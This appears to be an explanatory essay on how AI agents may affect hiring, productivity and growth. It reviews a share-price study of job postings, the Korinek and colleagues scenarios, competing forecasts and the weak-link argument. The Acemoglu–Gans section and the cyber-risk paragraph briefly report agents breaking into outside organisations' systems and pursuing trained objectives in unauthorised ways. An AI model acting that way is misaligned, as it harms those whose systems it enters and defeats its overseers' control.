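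4. They tested whether companies with higher exposure then advertised fewer jobs than others in the same industry with similar size, profits and recent share performance.

The second step estimates this equation for each company:

share return = constant + β × growth in agentic tokens + γ × market return + unexplained part

Both returns are measured above the return on a safe asset. β is the company's exposure, and a positive β means its shares tend to do better than expected from the market's return in weeks when agent use grows quickly. The researchers compare companies whose β differs by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average company and one just inside the top sixth.

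Over the following six months, the more exposed company's job postings grew by 2.11% less, and over nine months by 3.20% less. Exposure to AI use in general, calculated in a similar way, had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for exposure to agents.

They then looked at the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, fixing each company's exposure at its level three days earlier. Job postings at more and less exposed companies had shown no significant difference in any month since January 2024. After the release they diverged, and six months later the gap was 4.73% per standard deviation of exposure. When the researchers divided companies into four groups by exposure, without adjustment, postings grew 1.4% in the least exposed group and fell 6.3% in the most exposed.

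The next table shows the six-month effect by type of job, per standard deviation of exposure to agents, controlling for exposure to AI in general.

| Kind of job advertised | Effect on growth in postings |
|---|---|
| All jobs | −4.2% |
| Non-senior jobs | −4.5% |
| Senior jobs | −0.4%, not significant |
| Up to five years' experience required | −4.9% |
| Six or more years' experience required | +1.5%, not significant |
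| Advertisement expects use of AI tools | −0.2%, not significant |
| All other advertisements | −5.2% |

For a company with the average number of postings, the first row means about 82 fewer job advertisements out of 2,006 over six months. Advertised wages did not fall and may have risen slightly. We would expect this pattern if agents took over beginners' work while experienced staff supervised the agents.

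### What else the share prices could measure

A company's shares can rise with agent use because agents will cut its costs, because it sells something that agents need, or by coincidence. Borri and colleagues checked their measure of exposure against what companies tell investors. On average, 5.5% of companies mentioned AI agents in the main sections of their official reports over the next six months, and the share was 1.4 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of exposure. Even so, about 93% of companies one standard deviation above average didn't mention agents there.

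The effects also don't match what agents do best. Agents are most capable in software, yet the researchers found no clear effect on hiring among technology and telecoms companies, and the largest effect among health companies. Technology firms might be hiring people to build agents while needing fewer for other work, which would hide the effect, but that doesn't explain the result for health companies. Across occupations, the estimated fall after the release was 2.8% for production and transport jobs and 2.7% for sales and office jobs, although an agent can do much more of an office clerk's job than a lorry driver's.

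Occupations with high exposure scores didn't decline more than others either, whether the researchers used the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues or Anthropic's observed exposure. Those scores may be poor guides to what agents do, because they date from the chatbot era or count use of a single company's model. Or the share prices may reflect something besides agents.

Tariffs are one possible alternative explanation. The September measure uses 26 weeks of share prices, starting in the week of 2 April 2025, when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs and share prices fell sharply before recovering. Agentic token use on OpenRouter more than doubled between April and May, then fell by almost half in June. A company whose shares fell in April and recovered in May could therefore look exposed to agents when it was really exposed to trade policy. Makers of durable goods, which include car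 makers, had the highest average measured exposure to agents of any industry. Companies exposed to trade policy might well have cut back on hiring that winter.

Two findings count against this explanation. Tariffs should have affected hiring before the end of September, but the researchers found no difference in that period. The result from their main sample, which covers many starting dates, also holds when they use anywhere from 20 to 34 weeks of share prices. A different shock in the autumn could still have affected the results. The federal government shut down two days after Claude Code 2.0 came out, so any harm to companies from the shutdown would appear in the data at the same time as any effect of the new agent.

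Exposure alone also explains less than 1% of the differences in hiring between companies. A small average effect can be real, but an unmeasured cause can produce a small effect more easily than a large one. The study is good evidence that companies whose share prices move with agent use have hired less, but weaker evidence that agents caused this.

### Why fewer advertisements don't mean higher productivity

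Borri and colleagues measured advertisements, wages and investment, but not output or hours, so their results don't show whether productivity changed. Suppose a company with 10,000 staff runs 82 fewer advertisements and hires 82 fewer people as a result, leaving it with 0.8% fewer staff than it would have had. If it produces as much as before in the same hours per person, its productivity rises by 0.8%. If its output also falls by 0.8%, productivity doesn't change. If the remaining staff work longer to cover the gap, output per hour may not change.

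Job advertisements also don't measure hiring directly. A company posts fewer of them when fewer people leave, and it may stop hiring because its managers expect agents to do the work next year. In that case the company saves on wages before productivity rises, and productivity may not rise at all.

The estimates also compare companies with each other, so they don't give a national total. At nine months, postings had grown 7.1% in the least exposed quarter of companies and fallen 1.3% in the most exposed quarter. Some juniors whom exposed companies didn't hire may have found work at less exposed ones, and the effect on national productivity depends on how much they produce there.

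Studies of employment itself have found mixed results. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found weaker employment growth among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Borri and colleagues' study of job advertisements agrees about juniors but found no consistent pattern across occupations. Hampole and colleagues found that AI reduces demand for the tasks it can do, but that growth at the companies adopting it makes up for much of the loss. Carollo and colleagues judge the effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed so far, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

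## How much growth do estimates made since agents arrived imply?

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth published since late 2025 still range from almost nothing to an unprecedented boom. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that Anthropic's research institute published in September, gives the most detailed ones. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in the answer, but the paper lists all its assumptions, and readers can replace the ones they doubt. It describes three possible paths to the start of 2030, called modest, substantial and extreme, and doesn't assign probabilities to them.

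### The formula and its three results

Korinek and colleagues use the same task-based approach as Acemoglu. To a first approximation, their model gives:

gain in TFP = labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × diffusion share × gain per task

Labour's share is 0.6 in every scenario. The share of tasks is weighted by the wages firms pay for each task. The gain per task is the fall in the natural logarithm of the task's cost, so a gain of 0.30 means the task costs 26% less, 0.45 means 36% less and 0.80 means 55% less.

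For 2030, the three scenarios give:

- modest: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0072, or 0.7%
- substantial: 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.0324, or 3.2%
- extreme: 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144, or 14.4%

The full model gives gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over an economy without AI, counted from 2024. The larger figures shrink in the full model because tasks that AI makes much cheaper take up a smaller share of spending, the same problem that Hulten's theorem has with big changes.

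The starting point in mid-2026 is much lower. Korinek and colleagues take the share of affected tasks from Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which averages 14% across the economy. They set the diffusion share at 10% by judgement, well below the share of firms that use AI, because most adopters use it for few tasks and only some of the time. Multiplying the two shares gives 1.4% of the economy's work done with AI. With a gain per task of 0.30 to 0.45, AI had raised TFP by 0.25% to 0.38% by mid-2026, or between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year.

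The 14% is probably too low for this purpose, because observed exposure gives assistance half weight and the formula gives it full weight. If all the recorded use were assistance, the share would be 28% and the gain would double, but the gain would still be too small to show in the official statistics.

The scenarios assume that the share of affected tasks and the diffusion share follow S-shaped curves, while the gain per task stays flat or rises in a straight line. Filling in the years between gives these TFP gains since 2024, using the first-order formula:

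| Scenario | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.25% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Extreme | 0.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 14.4% |

In Brown (2026), *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek says the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and gains are growing. The table suggests that productivity data could rule out the extreme scenario by mid-2027, since that scenario would add over a percentage point to TFP growth in a single year. The modest and substantial scenarios would differ by only about a quarter of a point over that year, a difference that ordinary swings and revisions in the data could easily hide.

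### What drives the spread

The TFP gain in the extreme scenario is 20 times the gain in the modest one. Diffusion is 3 times higher, the gain per task 2.7 times and the share of affected tasks 2.5 times, so all three matter about equally. Because the formula multiplies them, raising only one has a much smaller effect. Raising only diffusion in the modest scenario to its extreme value increases the TFP gain from 0.7% to 2.2%. Raising only the gain per task increases it to 1.9%, and raising only the share of affected tasks increases it to 1.8%.

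In the substantial scenario, the diffusion share quadruples between mid-2026 and 2030, while the share of affected tasks roughly doubles and the gain per task rises by less than a third. Most of the growth therefore depends on people using AI more often for work it can already help with.

Agents can add only so much without wider use. To raise the modest scenario's 0.7% to 3.2% only by increasing the gain per task, AI would have to cut the cost of each task by 74%. To do so only by reaching more tasks, AI would have to affect 90% of the economy's tasks, but the management, professional, sales and office occupations that Korinek and colleagues treat as open to AI account for only 62%.

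### Why the terms differ from Acemoglu's

The modest scenario looks like a copy of Acemoglu's 2024 calculation, which also multiplies four numbers and gives almost the same result.

| Acemoglu's term | Value | Korinek and colleagues' term, modest scenario | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | Share of tasks AI affects, weighted by pay | 20% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | Diffusion share | 20% |
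| Saving in labour cost | 27% | Fall in the cost of a task | 26% |
| Labour's share of cost in exposed industries | 53.5% | Labour's share of all income | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | TFP gain | 0.7% in six years |

Acemoglu's 23% is the share of exposed tasks that would be cost-effective to automate, while the diffusion share measures how much of the work people actually use AI for. Suppose it would save wholesalers money to have agents reconcile every supplier's statement, but they use agents for only one statement in five. Acemoglu's formula counts the whole task, while Korinek and colleagues' counts a fifth of it. AI could become cheap enough to make nearly every exposed task worth automating, which would raise Acemoglu's 23% towards 100% without changing the diffusion share.

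The labour shares are also used differently, since Acemoglu uses his to convert a saving in wages into a saving in total cost, while Korinek and colleagues use theirs to convert a share of all wages into a share of GDP.

The share of affected tasks also means different things in mid-2026 and in 2030. The mid-2026 share measures what people use Claude for. The 2030 values of 20%, 30% and 50% are assumptions that span the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of what AI could do. Some of the rise from 14% to 30% may therefore come from the change in what is measured.

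The estimates also cover different lengths of time. The MIT Stone Center converts the totals to annual rates and gets 0.07 percentage points a year for Acemoglu, 0.12 for the modest scenario, 0.51 for the substantial one and 2.10 for the extreme one. Even in the modest scenario, AI raises productivity about 1.7 times as fast as Acemoglu expected.

### Why GDP rises more than TFP

In the three scenarios, GDP ends up 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, more than twice the gain in TFP each time. The difference is mostly capital deepening. AI raises the return on capital, so firms buy more of it. Automated tasks also need computing equipment, where they used to need mainly a person's time.

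In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Capital's share of income is 0.4, so this adds about 5.5 points to the 3.1% from TFP. Higher unemployment subtracts about half a point, for a total of roughly 8%, close to the full model's figure.

In the model, the capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so making it 13.8% larger costs almost half a year's GDP. Spread over the three and a half years to 2030, this is about 14% of GDP a year on top of normal investment. By comparison, BMO Economics says the six largest US data centre companies plan to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which is less than 3% of US GDP.

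Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They justify this by noting that investors around the world finance computing equipment and that companies can build it in a year or two. When they cut the responsiveness of capital to a third, the GDP gain in the substantial scenario falls from 8.3% to 6.4%. Even the lower gain depends on a very large investment boom, so the TFP figures are a safer guide than the GDP figures.

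### What automation changes

This model has a separate term for agents, the share of AI use that is automation. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 in the modest scenario because about half of the conversations in Claude's chat service look like delegation. Among businesses that connect their software directly to Claude, the share is about three-quarters. The extreme scenario uses 0.9 to describe a world in which agents are the norm.

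This share does not appear in the TFP formula. Suppose a reconciliation costs the wholesaler £100 in wages, and AI cuts the cost to £64. If AI helps the clerk work faster, the £64 is still wages. If an agent does the whole job, the £64 goes to whoever owns the software and the computers. The wholesaler saves £36 either way, so TFP rises by the same amount in both cases.

The share does affect the rest of the economy. If we raise it from 0.5 to 0.9 in the model's first-order equations and keep everything else in the substantial scenario the same, the TFP gain stays at 3.2%. The GDP gain rises from about 7.7% to 9.8% because firms need more equipment, but the gain in the average wage falls from 3.1% to 2.0%. Labour's share of income drops from 57.5% to 55.7%, compared with 60% without AI. In this model, the shift from chat to agents affects who receives the income more than it affects productivity.

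The published scenarios also vary how many new tasks for people appear as AI takes over old ones, and how hard it is to change occupation. The full results for 2030 are:

| Compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the last year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
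| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in management, professional, sales and office jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Office workers do badly in the extreme scenario because firms need fewer of them and they can't easily become electricians or nurses. People already in those jobs gain, since the economy is much larger and AI can't do their work. Unemployment depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts. If office wages hardly fell, unemployment in the extreme scenario would reach 15.2% instead of 11.9%.

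The model also includes faster research, which the 2024 estimates left out, but even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. The effect is small because, in the model, AI raises research spending only by the same percentage as GDP, new ideas get harder to find, and the benefits take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, because they leave out some ways research could speed up automation.

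They also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August about what they expect from AI, and put the answers into the model. The median respondent's answers imply GDP 8.6% above the path without AI by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. This is evidence about public opinion, and only 3,259 people answered all five questions needed for the calculation. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% expected AI to save no time on a task that suits it.

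### Anthropic's earlier estimate

In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that the AI models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth for ten years, roughly doubling the recent rate. It based this on the 80% time savings that Claude had estimated from its own conversations, and stressed that this wasn't a prediction. According to BMO Economics, the corresponding figure for total factor productivity was 1.1 points a year.

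Anthropic cut its estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026. *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a blog post by the technology company gend.co, attributes the cut to a correction for task reliability. The earlier estimate had counted every attempt as a success, so the cut did not reflect a change in how well agents performed.

A bigger correction came in September, though Anthropic did not present it as one. Peter McCrory co-wrote both the November report and the scenarios with Korinek. An 80% time saving is a gain of 1.6 in the scenarios' logarithmic units, but the scenarios start from 0.30 to 0.45, about a quarter of that, because field trials and data from leading firms do not support a higher figure. Even the extreme scenario gets only halfway to 1.6 by 2030.

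If we convert Anthropic's revised estimate to TFP in the same proportion as the original one, it comes to 0.6 to 0.7 points a year, slightly above the 0.51 of the substantial scenario. The two figures rest on different assumptions. The older estimate combines a very large gain per task with tasks drawn from Claude's own users, while the substantial scenario combines a moderate gain with a rapid spread of AI.

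### The 20% projection

Merali projected that better models would raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The estimate puts the results of Merali's experiment with professionals into Acemoglu's framework:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199, or 19.9%

The first number, the share of exposed tasks, and the last, labour's share of cost, come from Acemoglu's work. The middle number is new. In the experiment, people with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, and each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. After five years of progress at that rate, halfway through the decade, people with AI would do 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ = 2.75 times as much per minute as people without it, or 175% more.

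Acemoglu's formula uses the cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who does 2.75 times as much per minute needs 36% of the time for the same work, so the saving is 64% and the formula gives a gain of 7.2%. The logarithmic measure from Korinek and colleagues gives 11.5%. All these measures nearly agree for small changes, so the choice made little difference to Acemoglu's 27%.

Merali also dropped Acemoglu's 23%, arguing that running the models costs almost nothing next to professional pay. But much of the cost of automation comes from fitting it to each workplace, as Svanberg and colleagues found for computer vision. Restoring the 23% would cut the 7.2% to 1.7%. The true share is probably higher than 23% by now, so 1.7% is too low, but the original 20% is far too high.

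The participants had only chatbots, so agents did not drive this projection. Each year of model progress cut the time spent on analysis and writing tasks by 10.7%, but it cut the time on tasks that required several steps in other software by only 4.8%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. That pattern might well reverse in an experiment with agents that operate the software themselves.

### Official and private forecasts

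According to BMO Economics, the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for US lawmakers, now expects generative AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. That would make output 1% higher by 2036. The added growth per year is in line with the modest scenario and somewhat above Acemoglu's estimate.

Most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, according to BMO Economics. BMO itself thinks the effect is closer to 0.1 than to 1.0. The executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected slightly more, just under half a point a year.

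### Acemoglu in 2026

Acemoglu's estimate has barely changed since agents arrived. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June, in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that Acemoglu expects AI to raise TFP by about 0.55% over ten years, close to the 0.53% he calculated in 2024 after allowing for hard tasks. He expects firms to automate about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term and GDP to rise by 1% to 1.5%.

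His main argument about agents is that they don't switch fluidly between the tasks in a job the way people do. A single job can combine 30 tasks, he said in a May interview with MIT Technology Review, which CuencaHighLife reposted. MIT Stone Center quotes him calling the marketing of agents as replacements for people "just a losing proposition". He wants developers to design agents to improve what people can do.

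Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff's work supports Acemoglu's argument, since agents met most of the requirements of many tasks but all the requirements of none. But his argument counts more against agents replacing whole jobs than against productivity growth. If an agent can do eight of the 30 tasks a wholesaler's clerk does, the wholesaler still needs the clerk, but those eight tasks cost less. Acemoglu's formula adds up savings on tasks, whether or not any job disappears.

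He also thinks that companies have built few good applications. 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article he published in July, cites speech recognition as the precedent. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program, was 95% accurate in 1997, but company takeovers, a poor choice of markets and compatibility problems meant consumers gained little for two decades. The comparison works well for the commercial obstacles, which a better model does not remove, but less well for compatibility, because agents can operate existing software and help firms write the code to connect it.

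In the same article, Acemoglu predicts that AI will be able to completely replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. For a rough comparison, multiplying the share of affected tasks by the diffusion share and the share of automation gives the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over by 2030 in each scenario. This is 2% in the modest scenario, 9% in the substantial one and 27% in the extreme one. His prediction allows for more automation than the modest scenario, but over a longer period.

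Acemoglu doesn't rule out large gains, but he told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. He also thinks AI would help more if it let people do things they could not do before, as podcasts expanded the demand for news. Much of his disagreement with the extreme scenario is therefore about how capable AI will become, rather than how to calculate its effects.

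His evidence, however, mostly predates agents. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, slides for the World Bank, Acemoglu (2026) lists trials of assistants from 2023 as evidence that AI can raise productivity, and calls the overall results "mixed". The Alibaba trial and the GitHub study, which bear more directly on agents, found gains for the people who used agents, but much smaller gains by the time the work reached customers or became finished software.

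### Gans's replies

In October Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on social media, and Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, answered them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects both sides. They disagree about how to develop and control AI, and the answer would affect how fast AI spreads.

Acemoglu first asked whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". He had in mind the agents that broke into other organisations' systems this year. He suspects that they pursued the measures they were trained on in ways nobody had authorised, and he expects such failures to become more likely as people demand more of AI. According to Gans, Acemoglu's remedy is to restrict AI to safe domains.

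Gans replied that an AI could be both superintelligent and distorted, which AI safety researchers have long worried about. He agreed that AI has no neutral objective, because people at the companies choose what to train it for and may pass on biases that users don't notice. But he rejected the walls because he thinks they would have prevented most of today's uses of AI, including those by start-ups, and would leave experiments to a few organisations. He would rather deal with harm after it occurs, as we do with people. Gans admits he is biased, because his own AI product would probably fall outside the walls.

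Walls would limit two terms in the growth formula, the share of tasks AI affects and how widely firms use it. They would also make it harder to find the new tasks that Acemoglu hopes will bring the largest gains, since people usually discover new uses by trying things out. But Gans's approach could also slow growth. An agent that breaks into a customer's systems could lead many firms to withdraw the access that agents need, and dealing with harm afterwards works badly if the damage is large or hard to trace.

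### Which estimates changed because of agents

The next table lists the new estimates by size. The annual rates for the scenarios come from the MIT Stone Center. For Acemoglu and Merali, the annual rate is the ten-year total divided by ten.

| Estimate | Quantity | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, June 2026 | TFP | 10 years | 0.06 |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2026 | TFP | to 2036 | 0.1 |
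| Korinek and colleagues, modest | TFP | 2024–2030 | 0.12 |
| Most private-sector economists | Labour productivity | 10 years | 0.1–0.3 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | TFP | 2024–2030 | 0.51 |
| Anthropic, revised | Labour productivity | 10 years | 1.0–1.2 |
| Anthropic, original | Labour productivity | 10 years | 1.8 |
| Merali | Productivity | 10 years | 2.0 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | TFP | 2024–2030 | 2.10 |

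None of these estimates is higher because of measured savings from agents. Merali's is high because of faster chatbots, a missing cost term and an overstated saving. Anthropic's November estimate is high because it relied on Claude's guesses about time savings and ignored failures, and correcting for failures lowered it. Acemoglu considered agents and kept his estimate. BMO Economics describes the official and private forecasts as estimates for generative AI as a whole, with no separate figure for agents.

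In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, the clearest effect of agents is to raise the share of automation, which leaves the first-order TFP gain unchanged. Agents could also be why AI reaches half of all tasks or cuts their cost by 55%, as the extreme scenario assumes. But these are assumptions about 2030, and the ratings that Korinek and colleagues cite for the reach of AI date from 2023. Those ratings already counted tasks that a model could speed up only with extra software around it, so economists' measures of AI's potential included some of what agents now do even before agents existed.

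## What could hold growth down even if agents can do most office work?

Producing almost anything takes several kinds of work, and agents can do only some of them. As agents make office work cheap, output increasingly depends on work they can't do, such as driving, nursing and building. Economists call these tasks bottlenecks or weak links. They hardly matter when AI saves a few per cent, but they would limit growth a great deal at the speeds some AI companies expect.

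### A worked example

Suppose the wholesaler needs 30 minutes of office work and 70 minutes of packing and driving to fill one order, and agents take over the office work at no cost. If the office staff stay at their desks, the firm delivers no more than before, because its packers and drivers are already busy. If the office staff become packers and drivers, the 100 minutes that used to fill one order now fill 100 ÷ 70 = 1.43 orders, and better agents can't raise that figure because each order still takes 70 minutes of packing and driving.

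This assumes that office work can't make up for any of the packing and driving. In reality, agents might plan better routes, so that fewer lorries run half empty. The elasticity of substitution measures how much of this is possible. At zero, as in the example, nothing makes up for a missing driver. At 0.5, firms use about 5% more office work per hour of driving when its relative price falls by 10%. The general formula, for elasticities below one, is:

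output after ÷ output before = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending on the tasks that become free, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is one or more, no task is essential, and the formula's result grows without limit.

The table applies this to a whole economy in which tasks worth 30% of spending become free. That is about four-fifths of office work, since the occupations that Korinek and colleagues treat as open to AI earn 62% of pay, and pay is 60% of income, which puts office work at about 37% of income.

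| Elasticity | Output if freed workers and equipment move to other tasks | Extra growth a year over 10 years | Extra growth a year over 20 years | Output if nothing moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 times | 3.6% | 1.8% | unchanged |
| 0.3 | 1.66 times | 5.2% | 2.6% | 1.17 times |
| 0.5 | 2.04 times | 7.4% | 3.6% | 1.43 times |

The extra growth comes on top of the usual 2% or so a year. In the most favourable case, growth would average about 9.5% a year for ten years and then fall back to 2%. Over twenty years, it would average between 3.8% and 5.7% a year, depending on the elasticity.

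These figures assume that agents cost nothing to run and check, and that workers can change occupations immediately, for example from accountant to electrician. Both assumptions push the figures up, while leaving out new products, faster research and the additional equipment that firms would buy pushes them down.

### How strongly do tasks depend on one another?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has made the best-known case that weak links could hold growth down. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the computer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which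 matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI may well speed up growth, but only after it has removed the vast majority of the weak links. The idea goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Aghion, Jones and Jones argued that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

How much this matters depends on the elasticity. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 and gives two kinds of evidence for it. First, most studies of how easily firms swap workers for machines find values between 0.3 and 0.7, which are upper limits for tasks because a firm can also change which tasks it gives to machines. Second, the share of income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing became vastly cheaper. If computing could easily replace other things, that share would have risen.

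Jones and Tonetti also used past automation to see how weak links have shaped growth. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several industries and in private business as a whole, and estimate which of them machines did in each decade. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared, because better machines alone add little when people still do the remaining tasks in the old way.

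The same calculation gives a loss of 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and 134% at 0.5. A loss above 100% means productivity would have fallen while machines were getting better, which is hard to believe. So the history, as Jones and Tonetti measured it, fits a low elasticity better than a moderate one. But their measurements rely on ChatGPT's judgement of the past. When they halved the rate of automation that ChatGPT had reported, the machines' lead over people shrank from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

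Their estimates for AI look small at first. Software is 2% of GDP, so making all of it free would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 0.9% at 0.3. If AI did all the work of half the labour force at no cost, GDP would rise by about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) attributes that 19% to replacing half of all economic inputs, but it applies to half of labour's pay, which is a third of GDP.

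That gain assumes that the displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If they moved to the remaining work and were as productive there as the people already doing it, the same formula would give 78%. The lower figure is the better guide over a few years because people change occupation slowly, but the higher one is closer over twenty years.

Jones and Tonetti simulated two scenarios in which automation also speeds up research. In the first, machines improve as fast as they have in private business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. The second scenario already overstates growth, since it starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

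Critics object mainly to the pace. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports that Jones's fastest scenario now reaches 13% growth by 2040, but expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in private business, and 4.2% in the computer industry. Tasks worth 30% of all spending are half of all paid work, and automating that half would take about 41 years at the first rate and 17 at the second. The ten-year column in the table therefore assumes that agents spread through offices faster than automation has spread through the computer industry.

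### What double-digit growth would require

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are improving extremely fast, but they call economic growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline, though they don't present it as a forecast.

They suggest asking how rich people will be in 15 years, since growth rates are hard to picture. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Their baseline of 4.5% growth isn't pessimistic. After 15 years, it would make output 44% higher than the usual 2% would, about the same gain as in the wholesaler example, where agents do the office work for free and every displaced worker finds other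 work.

Moll and Imas argue that standard growth theory allows for an explosion, but only if five conditions all hold.

Agents make fast automation across the whole economy more likely than chatbots did, because they can work with the software that firms already have, and the length of software tasks they can complete has been doubling every few months. But they can't do physical work such as rewiring a house. By Korinek and colleagues' definition of office work, agents can reach at most about 37% of spending. The rest needs robots, whose progress the scenarios leave out. Firms are also slow to adopt agents, even where they work well.

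**Continued high spending on what AI automates.** This condition fails whenever things that become cheap take up a smaller share of budgets. With an elasticity of 0.5, the effect looks like this for tasks that start at 30% of spending:

| Cost of the automated tasks | Their share of spending | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30% | 1.00 times |
| A tenth | 12% | 1.58 times |
| A hundredth | 4% | 1.88 times |
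| Free | 0% | 2.04 times |

The first tenfold fall in cost raises output by 58%, but the next raises it by only 19%, because by then people spend nearly all their money on things that AI has not made cheaper. As examples, Moll and Imas list messy jobs, scarce physical inputs such as land, and "relational goods", for which customers want a person. A parent may not want a robot to run a nursery, even if it could.

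The elasticity might be higher than 0.5, which would allow more growth. Korinek and colleagues took that value from an earlier study and note that estimates for occupations range from below one to above one. At 0.9, making tasks worth 30% of spending free would multiply output by 35. Firms can also redesign products to use more of what is cheap, as they did with plastics, so the elasticity is probably higher over decades than over a few years. But the income share of computers fell by almost a third, which should not have happened if the elasticity for computing had been near one.

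**Buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest in producing it.** Suppose that the capital stock has to grow as fast as output, is worth 3.5 years of GDP and loses 5% of its value each year, as in the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues. Then the share of GDP that must go into investment is:

investment share = 3.5 × (growth rate + 5%)

Investment would have to be about a quarter of GDP at 2% growth, just over half at 10%, and 70% at 15%. To reach the higher shares, households would have to consume a much smaller share of output for years, or foreigners would have to lend on a huge scale. Firms might also hesitate to build when automation is reducing their customers' pay. The scenarios don't include this effect, because their model leaves out how job losses could reduce demand and lead to more job losses.

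Optimists can reply that investment adds to demand, and that central banks can cut interest rates when spending is weak. Automation would also make machines and buildings cheaper, and an office agent needs less equipment than a factory does. Spending on data centres suggests that investors will invest ahead of a boom they expect, although that spending is a small part of the investment that 10% growth would require.

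**Cyber incidents could destroy a lot of value.** Agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, and criminals could do much more harm with the same skills. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. An attacker has to break only one essential part of a system, such as the banks' payment network, to stop everything that depends on it.

A single cyberattack would have little effect on annual growth. An attack that shut down a tenth of the economy for a week would reduce the year's output by 0.2%, and firms would later make up part of that loss. AI can also find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them. Cyber risk would slow growth more if attacks were so frequent that firms cut agents off from their ledgers and mailboxes, because firms would then lose the savings on every task that needs that access. This seems the weakest of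 the five obstacles if defences keep pace, but nobody has shown that they will.

**Research that accelerates itself.** If AI automates research, better technology could make research faster. More of the disagreement about explosive growth depends on this condition than on any other, because faster research could also produce the robots and cheap energy that the other conditions require.

Moll and Imas add that GDP may miss some of what people gain. A free tutor that replaces a paid one improves the family's life but removes a sale from GDP. Conversable Economist makes a similar point about health: research with AI might add years of healthy life that GDP doesn't count.

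### The case for explosive growth

People who build AI expect much more. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. They also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which allows for 30% a year or more, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who expects the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s.

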